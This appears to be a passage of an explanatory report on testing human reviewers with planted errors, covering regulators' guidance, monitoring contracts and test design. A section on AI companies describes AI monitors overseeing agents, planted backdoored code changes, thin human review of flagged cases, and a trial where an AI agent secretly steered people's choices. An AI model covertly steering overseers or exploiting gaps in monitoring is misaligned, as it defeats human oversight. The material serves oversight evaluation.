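The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regularly introducing anomalies to test the people who supervise automated decisions, and recording how accurately and quickly they respond. It limits this to tests that don't affect any individual or impair the supervisors' performance.

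Invented cases also let the researcher compare officials who get a case with a faulty AI draft to officials who get the same case with no draft. If 80% of the officials without a draft decide correctly, but only 50% of those with one do, lack of knowledge isn't the main problem.

Planting errors in a legislator's bill requires stricter limits. Once a member has filed the bill, colleagues, journalists and the public may rely on the text, and nobody can take back a vote. Planted errors belong only in drafts that haven't left the member's office, or in a mock bill that everyone involved knows will never be filed.

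The member should also be the one who authorises the test. If a government department could test legislators, it could use the results to embarrass its opponents. A neutral service, such as the legislature's drafting office, could run the tests, give each member their own results and publish only the combined figures.

Public offices often have to archive their drafts and release them on request. The researcher should file every test copy together with the register of planted errors, so that someone who finds a copy years later doesn't mistake it for a real proposal.

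### Giving the approver something to find

Paying approvers for each objection would encourage them to object to everything, and paying them the same whatever they report would give them no reason to read the drafts. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that deals with both problems.

Rahman's working paper *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010) gives the example of a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till every night and tell her whether it matches the bills. She is too busy to check his work, so on some nights she secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports that everything matches. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage unless he counts the till.

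The payments need to be large enough to make reading worth the effort. Suppose 1 in 20 documents contains a planted error. Under a formula adapted from Rahman's, the office pays an approver 20 units for catching an error, about 1.05 units for correctly passing a clean document, and nothing for a wrong answer. An approver who passes everything unread, or objects to everything unread, earns an average of 1 unit per document. One who reads every document and always gets the answer right earns an average of 2. Reading is worthwhile if the approver would do it for less than 1 extra unit per document.

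The rarer the planted errors, the larger the reward for catching one has to be. With 1 in 100 documents altered, the reward would be 100 units. Planting also uses resources. In Rahman's second example, the owner occasionally tells a worker to do nothing, to see whether the monitor notices, and the firm loses that work. For documents, the main resource is the time it takes to write the errors and remove them.

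Ann's contract would have to change before an office could use it for approvals. If a thief took money on a night when Ann didn't, Bob would lose his wage for reporting it. Similarly, an approver would go unpaid for finding a natural error in a document with no planted error. The office would have to reward every correct objection, which means checking the objections.

Rahman also accepts that the contract fails if the worker tells the monitor about the secret instruction, because then neither would have to make any effort. Rahman gives a version of the payments that removes the worker's reason to volunteer this information, but the monitor could still buy it from the worker.

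*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) is more pessimistic. It models a chain of guardians who watch one another and care only about money. If rewards and penalties are limited, and neighbours in the chain can make corrupt deals, nobody can keep the guardians honest. Most approvers presumably care at least somewhat about doing their job properly, so the result is a warning against relying on money alone.

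For most offices, making it easier for reviewers to object is probably more useful than paying them for the errors they catch. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an algorithm that sorted Polish job seekers into three groups between 2014 and 2019. Advisers could override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document, adds that a trainer had warned staff they would have to explain any corrections to the ministry. An adviser in that position might read every case and still approve the algorithm's choice.

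The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can make people less willing to question an algorithm. An approver who fears looking foolish for a mistaken objection may keep quiet. Thanking people for reasonable false alarms should help.

The planted errors should also vary in whom they favour. The EDPS describes experiments in which 1,400 professionals tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. An executive may be quicker to spot a contract that overcharges the company than one that overcharges the customer.

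### Gaming the test

Approvers may learn what the planted errors look like and search for those instead of reading. A researcher can check for this by holding back one kind of error until the last two months. Suppose the calibration group finds wrong dates and missing conditions equally easy to spot, but the approvers catch 80% of the wrong dates, which they have seen all year, and only 20% of the missing conditions, which have just appeared. The approvers have probably learned to search for the kinds of planted error they have seen before. Another sign is that they catch more planted errors over time without reporting more natural ones.

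Tip-offs are harder to prevent, because the person who prepared the document often has to know about the test. It helps to tell as few people as possible. When several people receive the same draft, the researcher can also plant different errors in each copy to help detect tip-offs. Suppose one committee member's copy has the wrong starting date for a new law, and another's has the wrong fine. If the second member objects to the starting date, which is correct in that copy, someone has probably passed on a warning.

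Many approvers will run the draft through an AI checker. Naito cites an estimate that AI systems wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. A researcher testing the office as a whole should treat the checker as legitimate and leave it in place, but when the test is of an individual approver, the checker can make someone who reads nothing look diligent.

Before the test, the researcher can run every altered draft through the usual AI checkers and sort the errors into those the checkers catch and those they miss. A false statement about the approver's own actions, such as "as you agreed with the supplier on 3 March" when no such meeting took place, often works well in the second group, because an AI checker without access to the approver's diary cannot detect the error.

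Suppose the calibration group catches 90% of the errors that the AI checkers can find and 90% of those they can't. If approvers catch 70% of the first kind and 10% of the second, the formula gives an r of 78% for the first and 11% for the second. The 11% is the better estimate of how much the approvers themselves read. If a planted error is a false statement about the approver's own actions, the researcher has to write a separate one about each person in the calibration group, because they couldn't recognise the approver's version as false.

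### The people behind AI monitors

AI companies have the same problem on a larger scale. Their AI agents do much of the work of developing new models, other AI systems monitor those agents, and people examine a small selection of the cases the monitors flag. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that companies report how well this oversight works. The proposal comes from Apollo Research, which has tested AI monitors by planting failures in agents' work.

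It includes two measures based on planted errors. The first is the share of planted flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. For the second, companies would report how often people override deliberately flawed proposals from AI agents on major decisions reserved for people, such as whether to deploy a model.

Pistillo and colleagues report that nobody has run, or at least made public, a comparable test of the human reviewers behind the monitors. They note that Anthropic did not extensively evaluate its human review step and that OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

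The share of flaws that go uncaught would help judge the whole system, but it would show little about how well the human reviewers catch them. At Anthropic, monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them, or 1 in 2,000. If the company planted 1,000 flaws and the monitors flagged them all, a random selection would probably send none or one to a person. In practice, filters pick out the most worrying cases, but most planted flaws would still never reach a human reviewer.

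To test the reviewers, the company would have to put flawed cases directly into their queue. Two a week among the 50 would provide about 100 results a year, enough for a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for the group, or somewhat more if there are only a few reviewers.

The override measure tests people more directly. Scores may be low, since Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time. But companies would also need to include sound proposals as controls, and a company may make only a few dozen such decisions a year, which leaves room for very few planted ones.

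### What laws and regulators ask for

Some regulators outside AI already require tests of this kind. Pistillo and colleagues cite American airport screening and clinical laboratories, which must process samples whose contents they don't know alongside patients' samples or face sanctions.

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent. Its Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, including by detecting anomalies, avoiding too much reliance on the output and overriding it. It doesn't set a detection rate or require anyone to measure one. Its most concrete rule about checking applies to certain biometric systems, where at least two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

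National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed these obligations for AI used in areas such as employment, education and credit assessment. They will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. An AI-drafted budget memo would usually fall outside them anyway.

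Several regulators recommend planted errors without requiring them. The EDPS names threat image projection as a model for keeping supervisors of automated decisions alert, but describes its checklist as a self-assessment tool, not a test of compliance. The Dutch authority's consultation document suggests regular "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers notice. *Human review*, part of the audit guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists a similar exercise among its options to consider.

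Singapore's framework for AI agents, which the government presents as guidance, is less specific. It suggests auditing how effective human approvals are, according to Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations*. In the United States, Pistillo and colleagues find that existing and proposed laws mostly do not require AI companies to disclose how much review and decision-making they have handed to AI agents.

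Regulators may be reluctant to go further because of the work involved. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments that measure whether people detect wrong outputs. A checklist takes little effort, but an organisation can tick every box while its reviewers catch nothing. Experiments measure detection directly, but they need specialist staff, and the results may not apply to another office or to the next version of the AI system. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and an experiment where the checklist leaves doubt. A ministry could probably find 231 hours for a test like the one above, but a firm with one approver would need much of that time and learn little from a dozen planted errors.
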